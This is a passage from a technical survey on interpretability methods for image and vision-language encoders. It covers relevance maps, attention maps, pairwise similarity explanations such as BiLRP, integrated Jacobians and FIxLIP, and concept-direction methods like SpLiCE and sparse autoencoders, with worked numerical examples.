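HiLRP is mainly meant for newer transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to parts of the image. The paper compares it with AttnLRP, which has no rules for these operations, on 100 images per network. The table gives the share of maps whose most relevant pixel lies on the object, and the total relevance across the pixels as a fraction of the class score.

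| Network | Top pixel on object: AttnLRP | Total: AttnLRP | Top pixel on object: HiLRP | Total: HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 98% | 3.08 | 96% | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 80% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 84% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 93% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 89% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.16 |

AttnLRP's maps highlight the objects even when their values sum to zero, so a test of object overlap would miss the failure. HiLRP avoids totals of zero, but its pixel values add up to only 13% to 77% of the score, so they are not literal shares of it. The paper attributes the gap to the γ adjustment in the earliest layers and claims exact conservation only between tokens.

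HiLRP's maps agree fairly well with Shapley values estimated over image segments. On 50 images, the rank correlation was 0.53 for two of the networks and 0.42 for EfficientViT-B2. Integrated gradients reached only 0.19 to 0.28. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients, matched HiLRP within the margin of error on the same two networks but fell to 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2.

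All these figures concern class scores. For encoders without labels, HiLRP explains the cosine between an image and its mirror image. The paper applied this to the same inputs on six public encoders that share the ViT-B architecture but were trained differently. CLIP's label-free maps overlapped least with objects. The paper concludes that the training objective, not the architecture, determines which evidence the maps highlight. The study used only 30 images, so it is stronger evidence that the maps differ than of how each objective shapes them.

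With the denominator held constant, these maps divide up a dot product, so a region can have a positive value while making the two views less similar, as the face does in the first table of this section. The paper's description of the maps as showing the evidence for the encoder's invariance to mirroring is therefore too strong.

### Grid patterns in transformer maps

Pixel-level maps of vision transformers often show a grid that follows the patch borders. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) trace this grid to the patch embedding and attention, and propose a way to remove it. They write each layer as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input. The gradient is then the sum of the matrix itself and a term for how the matrix changes with the input. DAVE drops the second term, which tends to be unstable, much as HiLRP holds attention weights constant.

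It then computes the map for 50 altered copies of the image, with random flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the image and added noise. It reverses the flips, rotations and shifts in each map, then averages the maps. Reversing them lines the object's pixels up again but moves the grid, which had stayed fixed as the image moved, to a different place in each map, so averaging blurs the grid away.

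Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps on grids of four photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive importance fell on the correct photograph. A map that spread importance evenly would score 25%. For DINO, DAVE scored 51.3%, compared with 50.0% for an earlier relevance method and 37.0% for integrated gradients. For DeiT III, a supervised transformer, DAVE scored 65.8% and the next best method scored 53.8%. The DINO maps explain the class scores of a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings, so the DINO result isn't direct evidence about maps of a similarity score.

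A map without a grid isn't necessarily more faithful, even if it looks better. If moving an object across a patch border changes the embedding, an exact map of that one image should show the border's influence. DAVE instead estimates what matters across many slightly moved versions of the image.

### Attention maps and register tokens

For DINO models, a simpler method is to plot the attention weights from the class token to the patch tokens in the last layer, which needs no backward pass. Caron and colleagues found that DINO's attention maps follow object boundaries, although the training used no outlines or labels. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) turned such maps into object outlines by averaging the attention heads and keeping patches above the mean. For a DINOv2 model, the overlap with human-drawn outlines (intersection over union) was 63.7% on ImageNet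 photographs and 58.1% on PASCAL VOC.

But an attention weight measures how much of a token enters the mixture, not what the token adds to it. Suppose the class token gives the sky a weight of 0.7 and the face, body and grass 0.1 each. The mixture is (0.4, 0.2), which points in the same direction as h, and the sky has contributed nothing despite its high weight. Attention maps of the last layer also omit the earlier layers, where the patch tokens exchanged information.

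Attention maps can also become clearer without the embedding improving. Nozawa and colleagues added two training losses that encourage heads to focus on different parts of the image. The maps' overlap with outlines on ImageNet rose to 67.3%, while classification performance fell slightly.

Many transformers also give high attention to a few apparently empty background patches. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) reports that Darcet and colleagues showed in 2024 that these networks reuse background tokens to store information about the whole image. Such tokens have unusually large norms (vector lengths). The remedy is to train the network with extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and can hold this information instead. Nozawa and colleagues averaged attention maps over ImageNet's validation images and saw artefacts for DeiT III, CLIP and DINOv2,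 but clearer maps for DINOv2 with registers.

A bright spot on an empty patch of sky can correctly show that the class token takes information from that position. This doesn't mean the sky's pixels matter, because the information stored there may come from the animal. Registers remove many of these misleading spots, but the class token may then get part of its information from the registers, which a map of patches leaves out.

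### Decoding single patches

Another shortcut treats each patch token as if it were the class token. For a classifier, the user applies the classification layer to every patch and plots each patch's score for the image's class. For CLIP, the user projects every patch into the shared space and computes its cosine similarity with a caption's embedding. Many researchers expect the patches on an elephant to score highest for "elephant".

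Schaffer and colleagues tested this expectation on dozens of models. They counted how often the patches on the object had a higher average score than those in the background:

| Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| DINOv2, base | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| DINOv2, large | 63.5% | 41.1% |
| DINOv2, giant | 75.6% | 96.8% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 98.4% | – |
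| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% | – |
| DeiT-B/16, supervised | 92.2% | – |
| DeiT-S/16, supervised | 1.4% | – |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | – |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3% | – |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5% | – |

For CLIP, the map is nearly always inverted, with the background scoring higher than the object. This was true of all 29 models in a collection of CLIP-style encoders of different sizes. Longer training and larger datasets mostly strengthened the effect. The SigLIP model, which Schaffer and colleagues trained themselves, uses a different loss and is also inverted. A model with inverted maps can still work well, as DeiT-S classified 90.6% of the images correctly.

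Registers don't explain the pattern. They raised the figure for the giant DINOv2 model by 21 percentage points but lowered it for the large one by 22. Token length doesn't explain it for the inverted classifiers either, because scoring DeiT-S by cosine, which ignores length, gave 1.3%.

The DINOv2 figures depend on a classification layer trained with labels, because DINOv2 itself has no classes to decode. That layer normally takes the class token and the average of the patches as input. Schaffer and colleagues trained a replacement that uses only the class token, and the results changed by at most 5.1 points. For the large model without registers, the result also depends on what the image shows. In the next-to-last layer, maps of animals are inverted, while maps of other objects show no clear direction, so reversing the sign of every map would not fix them.

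Small transformers trained on artificial images behaved just as unpredictably. In some settings, three training runs that differed only in random seed produced a normal map, an inverted map and one with no clear direction.

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a simple transformer can produce identical, optimal class scores with any of these three kinds of map. The four-region encoder shows how inversion can arise. Suppose each patch stores the negative of its vector, so that the face holds (−3, 0), and the last layer multiplies everything by −1 before adding it up. The embeddings of the full image, (4, 2), and of every masked image are unchanged. But the patches' dot products with h are now −12 for the face, −6 for the body, −2 for the grass and 0 for the sky, so decoding the patches this way ranks the sky first.

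## Explaining why two inputs are judged similar

A dot product of two embeddings depends on both inputs at once, so what makes it large is always a pair: something in one input and something in the other. In the four-region example, let the second image have two regions, the face of another animal (E) and a lawn (F):

E = (2, 0), F = (0, 2)

The second image's embedding is (2, 2), and its dot product with the first image's embedding, (4, 2), is 12. Each embedding is a sum of region vectors, so multiplying out the dot product gives one term for every pair of regions:

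| | E, face | F, lawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, face | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, body | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C, grass | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D, sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

A map of the first image contains only the totals on the right of the table, and a map of the second contains only those at the bottom. Even together, the two maps don't determine the values inside the table. A different encoder with a single coordinate could give the first image's regions the values 6, 4, 2 and 0 and the second image's regions 2/3 and 1/3. Its two maps would be identical to the ones above, but a third of the match between the faces would move to the lawn, so the first face would contribute 4 with the other face and 2 with the lawn. Someone with only the maps couldn't tell an encoder that matches faces with faces from one that matches everything with everything.

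The same problem arises when an image is compared with a caption. For "a dog chasing a cat", a single map may highlight both animals, and it would look the same if the encoder had matched "dog" with the cat and "cat" with the dog.

### BiLRP: multiplying relevance maps

In a real encoder the regions influence each other, so the pair contributions have to come from the network itself. An early method for this is BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, built from layer-wise relevance propagation. It makes one relevance map per image for every coordinate k of the embedding, multiplies the two maps pair by pair, and adds up the products:

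$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} R^{(k)}_i(x)\, R^{(k)}_j(y)$$

In the example, the relevance maps for the first coordinate assign 3 to A and 1 to B in one image, and 2 to E in the other. Multiplying these values across the images gives 6 for A–E and 2 for B–E. The second coordinate adds 2 for B–F and 2 for C–F, which completes the table. For networks with ReLU layers and no added constants, the table's values always sum to the dot product.

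The method needs two relevance passes per coordinate. Eberle and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, whose last feature layer has 8,192 values for a 128-by-128-pixel image, so they first projected these values onto 100 random directions. Their tables therefore explain the similarity after projection, which only approximates the original. The tables are also large, because two images of this size have 268 million pairs of pixels. Pooling the pixels into 8-by-8 blocks still leaves 65,536 pairs of blocks.

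Some of the matches were sensible, such as the eyes of one bird with the eyes of another, but others were not. In one pair of photographs, the similarity came from a small white calf at the edge of the picture rather than from the two large animals a viewer would compare. In a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, neighbouring frames had similar embeddings partly because of the corner flag, which didn't move. Someone who looked only at the similarity scores might have concluded that the network recognises a player in motion.

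The tables also showed that the similarity between two face photographs depended on little more than the eyes or nose at the last feature layer, but drew on more of the face at layer 17. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had lost details needed to tell people apart. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on each layer to recognise 605 people. Accuracy was 0.62 at layer 17 and 0.19 at the last layer.

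*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later used BiLRP in the same way to test whether models trained without labels judge images similar for the wrong reasons.

### Integrated Jacobians, step by step

BiLRP needs a suitable propagation rule for each type of layer. Moeller and colleagues avoid this by extending integrated gradients from one input to two, which requires only ordinary gradients. The score for an image x and a caption y is s(x, y) = f(x) · g(y), where f is the image encoder and g is the caption encoder. Cosine similarity also has this form if each encoder scales its output to length 1. The method uses a black image x′ and a caption y′ made of padding tokens as reference inputs.

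The derivation starts from a difference of four scores:

$$\Delta = s(x,y) - s(x',y) - s(x,y') + s(x',y')$$

The subtraction removes any part of the score that is present with only one of the real inputs. The same arithmetic works for single regions. In the example, the full score is 12, the score without A is 6, the score without E is 4, and the score without both is 4. The A–E entry in the table is therefore 12 − 6 − 4 + 4 = 6.

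Each difference is an integral of a derivative, so Δ is a double integral of the score's mixed second derivative, along a path from x′ to x and another from y′ to y:

$$\Delta = \int_{y'}^{y}\!\int_{x'}^{x} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

The image encoder never sees the caption, and the text encoder never sees the image. The double integral therefore splits into a product of two single integrals for each coordinate k of the embedding:

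$$\Delta = \sum_k \left(\int_{x'}^{x} \sum_i \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i\right)\left(\int_{y'}^{y} \sum_j \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial y_j}\,dy_j\right)$$

This step fails for models that mix image and text in their inner layers. As in integrated gradients, both paths are straight lines. The constant factor (x_i − x′_i) then comes out of the integral and leaves the average derivative along the line, which is the integrated Jacobian:

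$$J^x_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The matrix J^y is the same thing for the caption. Combining the two gives a value for each pair of features:

$$A_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\left(\sum_k J^x_{ki}\,J^y_{kj}\right)(y_j - y'_j)$$

The entries of A add up to Δ, apart from the error from replacing the integrals with sums over 50 points. They add up to the similarity only if the other three scores in Δ are close to zero or cancel out.

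If that condition fails, the table can leave out much of the similarity. Suppose the example encoder adds a constant (1, 1) to every embedding. The two images then have the embeddings (5, 3) and (3, 3), and their dot product is 24. The scores with one reference input are 6 and 8, and the score with both is 2, so Δ = 24 − 6 − 8 + 2 = 12. The table is the same as before, but it now accounts for only half of the similarity. The amount it leaves out can be calculated from the three reference scores, and here it is 6 + 8 − 2 = 12. CLIP may well behave like this, since an unrelated caption can reach about 60% of the matching caption's cosine.

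With a single integration step and references of zero, the formula becomes the product of two gradient-times-input maps, which Eberle and colleagues used as a baseline for BiLRP. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) similarly describes both methods as multiplying two Jacobian-like matrices, which BiLRP gets from propagation rules and the other method gets from integration.

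In practice, Moeller and colleagues go back only to the second-last layer of each encoder, because going all the way to the pixels would take a lot of computation. They add up the values within each token, which leaves one number for each pair of an image patch and a text token. To see what a phrase matches, a user adds up the values for its tokens and plots the result over the image. Starting from a box in the image gives a map over the caption instead. The same procedure works for two images or two texts. As with attention maps, a high value at a position doesn't have to come from the pixels there, because the method stops so late in the encoder.

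### What CLIP matches with what

Moeller and colleagues used this method to test how well CLIP models connect phrases with the regions they describe, although training only compares whole captions with whole images. They took captions mentioning an object that people had drawn a box around, and made a map for the phrase referring to that object. The table shows the median share of the map's positive values that fell inside the box, and how often the highest-ranked patch fell inside it. All the models are vision transformers of the same size. The first was trained by OpenAI and the second on LAION, a public collection of captioned images.

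| Model | COCO: share in box | COCO: top patch in box | Flickr30k: share in box | Flickr30k: top patch in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3% | 79.0% | 64.4% | 72.1% |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned | 78.0% | 82.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| LAION | 49.4% | 63.3% | 38.2% | 52.0% |
| LAION, fine-tuned | 71.1% | 83.2% | 54.6% | 61.8% |

Fine-tuning used captioned images from the same collection as the test images, with CLIP's usual objective and no bounding boxes. The LAION model's large gains suggest that it had not properly connected some words with their objects before fine-tuning. In one photograph, the original model gave the surfboard a negative value for the word "surfboard", while the fine-tuned model located the surfboard.

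The average share inside the box varied even more between objects, from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards in the LAION model before fine-tuning. Part of this gap probably comes from size, because even a uniform map would put more of its total inside a large box than a small one. But size can't easily explain why fine-tuning helped so much with the same objects.

Mismatches also seem to lower a caption's similarity score. In COCO photographs with two different objects, the value between a phrase and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The value between a phrase and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. A method that shows only positive evidence would leave out these negative values.

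All these figures compare maps with human boxes, so they measure localisation and depend on both the encoder and the explanation. Moeller and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing faithfulness. They replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one and checked whether this lowered the similarity and the value between the replaced word and the object's region. For 100 COCO captions edited by hand, each fell in 95.2% of cases. For captions generated from templates, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the region's value in 74.1%. So in at least 15% of the generated captions, the wrong word lowered the similarity but not the table's value for the object's region.

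They also sorted the worst cases, about 200 for each of three models, in which less than 20% of the positive values lay inside the box. There were five types:

- scenes whose contents usually occur together, such as bathrooms, offices and sports courts
- maps that spread slightly beyond the box
- objects that were partly hidden
- objects that the model confused with something else
- difficult or unusual scenes

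Scenes with correlated contents made up about half of the cases for every model. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP has difficulty separating things that nearly always appear together. This is plausible because a caption about tennis fits the racket, the player and the court equally well. If they are right, these maps reflect a failure of the encoder rather than the explanation, because a faithful map has to show the court when the encoder uses it.

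*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies the method to CLIP and uses the resulting pair values to predict where people look in a picture as they process a sentence.

### FIxLIP: fitting a table to masked inputs

Integrated Jacobians only cover pairs with one member in each input, so they leave out how parts of the same image jointly affect a cosine. In the example, the body alone has a cosine of exactly 1 with the second image, since (1, 1) and (2, 2) point the same way, and the face alone has 0.707. Together they have 0.857, which is less than the body alone. No table of non-negative contributions between the images can describe this drop, because it comes from the face and body being in the same image.

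FIxLIP, which Baniecki and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, includes such pairs. It treats the patches and text tokens as players in a cooperative game. For any set M of visible tokens, the value of the game is the cosine between the masked image and the masked caption. Hidden patches become zeros, and the text encoder's attention mechanism ignores hidden words, while the markers at the beginning and end of the caption stay in place. FIxLIP then approximates the game with a constant, a value for every token and a value for every pair:

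$$\hat{s}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The pairs can be a patch and a word, two patches, or two words. The explanation is the set of values that minimises the weighted squared error over all masks:

$$\sum_{M} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\big(s(M) - \hat{s}(M)\big)^2$$

Here n is the number of tokens. The weight of a mask is the probability of drawing it if each token stays visible with probability p. At p = 0.5 all masks have the same weight, and a higher p gives more weight to masks that hide few tokens. Baniecki and colleagues argue for a higher p because an image with most of its patches missing is unrecognisable and a caption with most of its words missing is ambiguous. The encoder's output for such inputs is weak evidence of how it handles normal ones.

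With many tokens, p restricts most masks to a narrow range of sizes. For 196 patches and 30 words, p = 0.7 leaves an average of 158 tokens visible, and almost always between about 140 and 176. At p = 0.5, the average is 113. Every mask counts equally at this setting, but nearly all of them hide roughly half the tokens because there are so many more such masks. The two settings therefore describe the encoder's behavior on almost entirely different inputs, and in practice neither includes the original image.

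The table can always be turned back into an ordinary map. The value of token i becomes

$$e_i + p\sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}$$

because each partner is visible with probability p. If the score is the plain dot product, the example's pair table fits every mask perfectly and the single-token values are zero. The first face then gets 3 at p = 0.5 and 4.2 at p = 0.7. As p approaches 1, its value approaches 6, which is the drop when the face alone disappears from the complete pair of images.

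### Making the fit affordable

With n tokens there are 2ⁿ possible masks, so FIxLIP has to sample them. It draws image masks and text masks separately, encodes each masked input once, and computes the cosine for every combination, rather than drawing masks in pairs and running both encoders for each pair. Like the integrated Jacobians, this depends on the two encoders being independent. Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million cosines per explanation, which would take only about 1,450 masked images and 1,450 masked captions if split evenly. For SigLIP 2, reusing the encodings made the encoder runs more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster.

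Two million combinations are not as good as two million independent samples, because each masked image appears in many of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the weighted error is correct on average and give limits for its variance. For an even split, these limits make the combinations equivalent to between about 724 and 2.1 million independent masks. The number for a particular encoder depends on how much the error varies with the image mask and the text mask separately.

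The number of pairs is a further obstacle. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 226 tokens in total, and so 226 · 225 / 2 = 25,425 pairs. Of these, 19,110 are pairs of patches, 435 are pairs of words, and only 5,880 combine a patch with a word. The values for pairs of patches depend on how the score changes from one masked image to another, so 1,450 different masked images cannot determine 19,110 of them. FIxLIP has two ways to shorten the list:

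- It can compute a cheap single map first, keep the 72 tokens with the largest values and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them. By the paper's default rule, that would be 10 words and 62 patches here.
- It can fit only the 5,880 pairs of a patch and a word, which gives up the pairs within each input.

Choosing tokens by their single values can discard the ones that make a table useful. For example, a patch that strongly supports "dog" and equally strongly contradicts "cat" may have a single value near zero and be removed.

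In one published example, the caption mentions a doll and its cosine with the photograph is high, as it should be. But the table shows that the strongest pair is the token "doll" and a patch where the word "dollar" is printed. A single map would have highlighted the patch without showing which word it matched.

FIxLIP doesn't use gradients or inner layers, so it carries over easily to other encoders. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies it to a medical one. Integrated Jacobians need fewer encoder runs than FIxLIP but more memory. When Baniecki and colleagues tried the published code on a CLIP model with 196 patches, it ran out of memory for captions longer than 24 tokens.

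### Cheaper ways to explain a match

Several methods explain a comparison without computing all the pairs. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* applies random masks to one input, keeps the other fixed, and produces a single map of the masked input. An earlier version weighted each mask by the distance between the masked input and the fixed one, as RISE does with class scores. But the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so all the masks had practically the same weight. Exaggerating the differences with an exponential function helped only when the function was tuned for each image. The final version therefore uses only the order of the distances. It subtracts the masks at one end of the ranking from those at the other, so the sign of each region in the map shows whether it brings the inputs closer together or moves them further apart.

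In a comparison between a bee and a fly, the bee's wings brought the images closer together and its stripes moved them further apart. The "embedding" here was a list of 1,000 class probabilities, but the method also works with CLIP. The method used 1,000 masks for most images, though some needed about 5,000 before the map stabilized.

Ranking makes the map look the same whether the masks change the distance by 0.5 or by 0.00005, so a user should also check the distances before concluding that a region matters.

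The share of pixels kept visible can also change which regions are highlighted. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", keeping between 1% and 10% of the pixels highlighted the wheels, which both vehicles have, while keeping between 20% and 90% highlighted the car's body. A few visible pixels can show a wheel that might belong to a bicycle, but with more of the picture visible, it clearly belongs to a car. FIxLIP's p raises the same issue, because the importance of a region depends on how much else is visible.

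Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, started with an even simpler method. They slid a 64-pixel black square over one image, kept the other image whole and recorded the drop in similarity, which takes 441 runs for a 224-pixel image. They point out that the similarity may hardly drop if the surroundings of the hidden region also appear in the other image. For instance, if two photographs were taken in the same garden, hiding the dog in one of them may have little effect because the gardens still match.

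To deal with this, they hid random rectangles in both images at once, using 100 pairs of masks. But when the similarity changes, it isn't clear which of the two rectangles caused it. They attribute the change to the image whose features have the smaller norm after masking, assuming that its rectangle covered the more strongly activated features. This is a guess rather than a measurement. The four-score difference from the integrated Jacobians would show directly which rectangle caused the change, but it requires encoding each image with and without its rectangle.

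Sammani and colleagues also proposed Interaction-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by how active they are in both images and how similar their gradients are. Moeller and colleagues describe it as a special case of their method with one integration step, but the formula in the original paper is different. It produces a map for each image by reducing the other image to one number per channel, so it cannot show which region of one image matches which region of the other.

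*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) converts the output of an existing single-map method for CLIP into pairs by explaining the map's values. It reports that this is much faster than computing pairs directly.

### When a single map is enough

If a user only wants to know which regions of one image contributed to a match, computing the pairs is unnecessary. Adding up the integrated-Jacobian values over all the caption's tokens gives

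$$\sum_j A_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_k J^x_{ki}\,\big(g_k(y) - g_k(y')\big)$$

This is ordinary integrated gradients for the image, with the caption's embedding minus the padding caption's embedding as the fixed vector r. For a CLIP model with 512 coordinates and 50 integration steps, this single map takes 50 backward passes, while the full Jacobian of the image encoder takes 25,600. Integrated gradients applies to encoders with two inputs as soon as one input is fixed, and it then gives the row totals, so the paper on human gaze goes too far in saying that the method does not apply to them.

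Totals are enough when the other input has only one part of interest, as in "a photo of a dog", or when the goal is to spot an obvious problem, such as a search engine for liver scans that relies on the spine. They are also enough when the comparison is with the average of a group of images, because there is no second set of regions to pair with.

For a caption with several objects, you can make a separate map for a short caption about each one. The maps show which parts of the image the encoder associates with a dog and which with a cat, but they explain the scores of the short captions, and the encoder may represent "dog" differently in "a dog chasing a cat". A table of pairs is better when the wording as a whole matters, or when two pictures each contain several things that could match.

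It is also better when contributions may cancel. In Moeller and colleagues' experiments, the value between a phrase and the wrong object was negative about two thirds of the time. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the dog's patches may therefore have a positive value with the word "dog" and a negative value with the word "cat". A single map could then show those patches as unimportant even though they affect the score through both words.

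## Finding what the directions in an embedding stand for

An importance map can put nearly all its weight on a dog without showing whether the encoder has recorded a dog, brown fur or a studio portrait. To find out, researchers look for concept directions, which are directions in embedding space that stand for something people can name. If an embedding is roughly a sum of such directions, a list of them and how much of each is present describes its content.

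A single coordinate rarely stands for a single concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe coordinates that respond to things as different as mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have coordinates, so concepts have to share coordinates. The four-region encoder, for example, stores three kinds of content (face, body and grass) in two coordinates.

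### Concepts that people have labelled

Network dissection, a method from 2017, labels a single unit of a network with a concept. It requires images in which people have outlined objects, materials and other concepts. For each concept, it divides the area where the outlines overlap with the unit's strong activity by the total area the two cover. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 100 patches, 60 of which show grass, and grass covers 140 patches in all. The score is 60/(100 + 140 − 60) = 0.33. If no other concept scores higher, the method labels the unit "grass".

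A concept activation vector, a method from 2018, is a direction in the embedding that stands for a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that contain the concept and images that don't, embeds both groups and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept direction v is at right angles to the classifier's boundary. The dot product ∇s · v measures how quickly a target score s rises as the embedding moves in that direction.

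A simpler version subtracts the mean embedding of one group from that of the other. In the four-region example, suppose the pictures with grass have embeddings (3, 1) for face and grass and (1, 2) for body and grass, while those without grass have (3, 0) for the face alone and (1, 1) for the body alone. The difference between the means is (0, 1), which is the vector for grass. But if every picture with grass shows the body and every picture without grass shows the face alone, the difference is (1, 2) − (3, 0) = (−2, 2), which reflects the absence of the face as much as the presence of grass.

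Both methods can find only concepts for which someone has prepared labelled images.

### Words as a dictionary

CLIP makes the labelled images unnecessary, because its text encoder can embed the name of a concept. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write an image's embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings. Their method, SpLiCE, solves

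$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i$$

Here z is the image's embedding, each column of C is the embedding of one word, and w holds the weight of each word. The first term penalises the difference between z and the weighted sum of the word embeddings. The second penalises the total weight, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Weights can't be negative because few concepts have a meaningful opposite.

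SpLiCE's vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of captions, after near-duplicates are removed. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, so SpLiCE subtracts the mean image embedding from each image embedding and the mean word embedding from each word embedding, then rescales the results to length 1.

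We can skip the subtraction in a small example. The embedding of the four-region image, scaled to length 1, is (0.89, 0.45). The vocabulary is "face" (1, 0), "body" (0.71, 0.71) and "grass" (0, 1).

| Vocabulary | λ | "face" | "body" | "grass" | Cosine of the sum with the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three words | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All three words | 0.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.95 |
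| Without "body" | 0.2 | 0.69 | – | 0.25 | 0.99 |

In the first row, "grass" gets no weight even though the image contains grass, because "body" already supplies the second coordinate and part of the first. Removing "body" from the vocabulary gives "grass" a nonzero weight. A weight of zero therefore shows only that other words in the vocabulary account for the vector more efficiently, and the concept may still be in the image. With the larger λ, only "body" remains, even though hiding the face changes this embedding the most.

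Bhalla and colleagues chose λ so that each image received between 5 and 20 words. Vectors rebuilt from these words classified images nearly as well as the original embeddings, but their cosine similarity to the originals was low, often no higher than when random vectors replaced the 15,000 vocabulary vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly non-semantic. Gaps in the vocabulary also contribute, since adding ImageNet's class names, such as "red-breasted merganser", clearly improved accuracy on ImageNet.

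The method also assumes that a picture's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. To test this, two photographs were placed in opposite corners of a blank picture, and the picture's embedding was approximated by a weighted sum of the photographs' separate embeddings. The weights were close to one half, as expected, and the cosine between the sum and the picture's actual embedding was about 0.76. The square of the cosine is the share of the embedding's squared length that the sum explains, so roughly 42% remained unexplained even though the picture contained only two known photographs.

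SpLiCE seems most useful for summarising whole collections. In CIFAR-100, the ten most common concepts in photographs labelled "woman" included "bra" and "swimwear", while the clothing terms for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". The researchers then checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 labelled "woman" showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

They also set the weights for glasses to zero, which lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses in portraits from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. This shows that each word's weight carries the information the word suggests. But the classifier received a vector rebuilt from the words, so the test doesn't show that CLIP's original embedding would lose its information about glasses.

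### Sparse autoencoders

SpLiCE needs a text encoder, which DINO models lack, and its dictionary is fixed in advance, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out. A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary from the embeddings themselves. It is a small network with two layers, trained on the outputs of a frozen encoder:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^\top a + b$$

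The first layer turns an embedding v into a longer list of activations a, where σ sets negative values to zero. The second layer rebuilds the embedding as a sum of learned directions, the rows of W_dec, each multiplied by its activation. A direction together with its activation is called a feature. In the basic version, training minimises

$$L = \|v - \hat v\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most activations at zero. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations, a design called TopK.

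Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean, so someone has to name them afterwards. The usual way is to collect the images that activate a feature most strongly and see what they have in common. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, automate this step. They average the embeddings of the strongest images, using a separate CLIP model, and give each candidate label t the score

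$$s(t) = \cos(\bar x, t) - \cos(\bar x, t_{\text{empty}})$$

where x̄ is the average and t_empty is the embedding of an empty text. The label with the highest score becomes the name. The subtraction is the same for every label, so it can't change which one wins, but a score near or below zero warns that even the best label fits poorly.

Dreyer and colleagues trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on the class token of several CLIP models. For one model, 17,455 features were active on at least 20 images, and the autoencoder's features received 5,363 different names. Principal components, a classical way of choosing directions, received fewer than 500. Some features matched none of the roughly 21,000 ImageNet categories used as labels, such as those for clip art, video-game graphics and maps of US states. For most features, though, the images that activated them most strongly didn't look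 much alike. Features with higher activations tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2 from 1.4 million photographs, with only 8 features active on each image patch. Different tasks used different features. Outlining objects relied on features that respond to borders, estimating depth relied on three families of visual cues, and classification used a much wider range of features.

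Two other approaches train readable features instead of explaining an existing embedding. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's own training, so the embedding itself consists of readable features and doesn't have to be reconstructed from them. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) train an adapter that turns frozen DINOv2 patch vectors into 50 readable features for classification. The explanations describe the adapter's features, not the directions of the DINOv2 embedding.

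### Does the name fit the feature?

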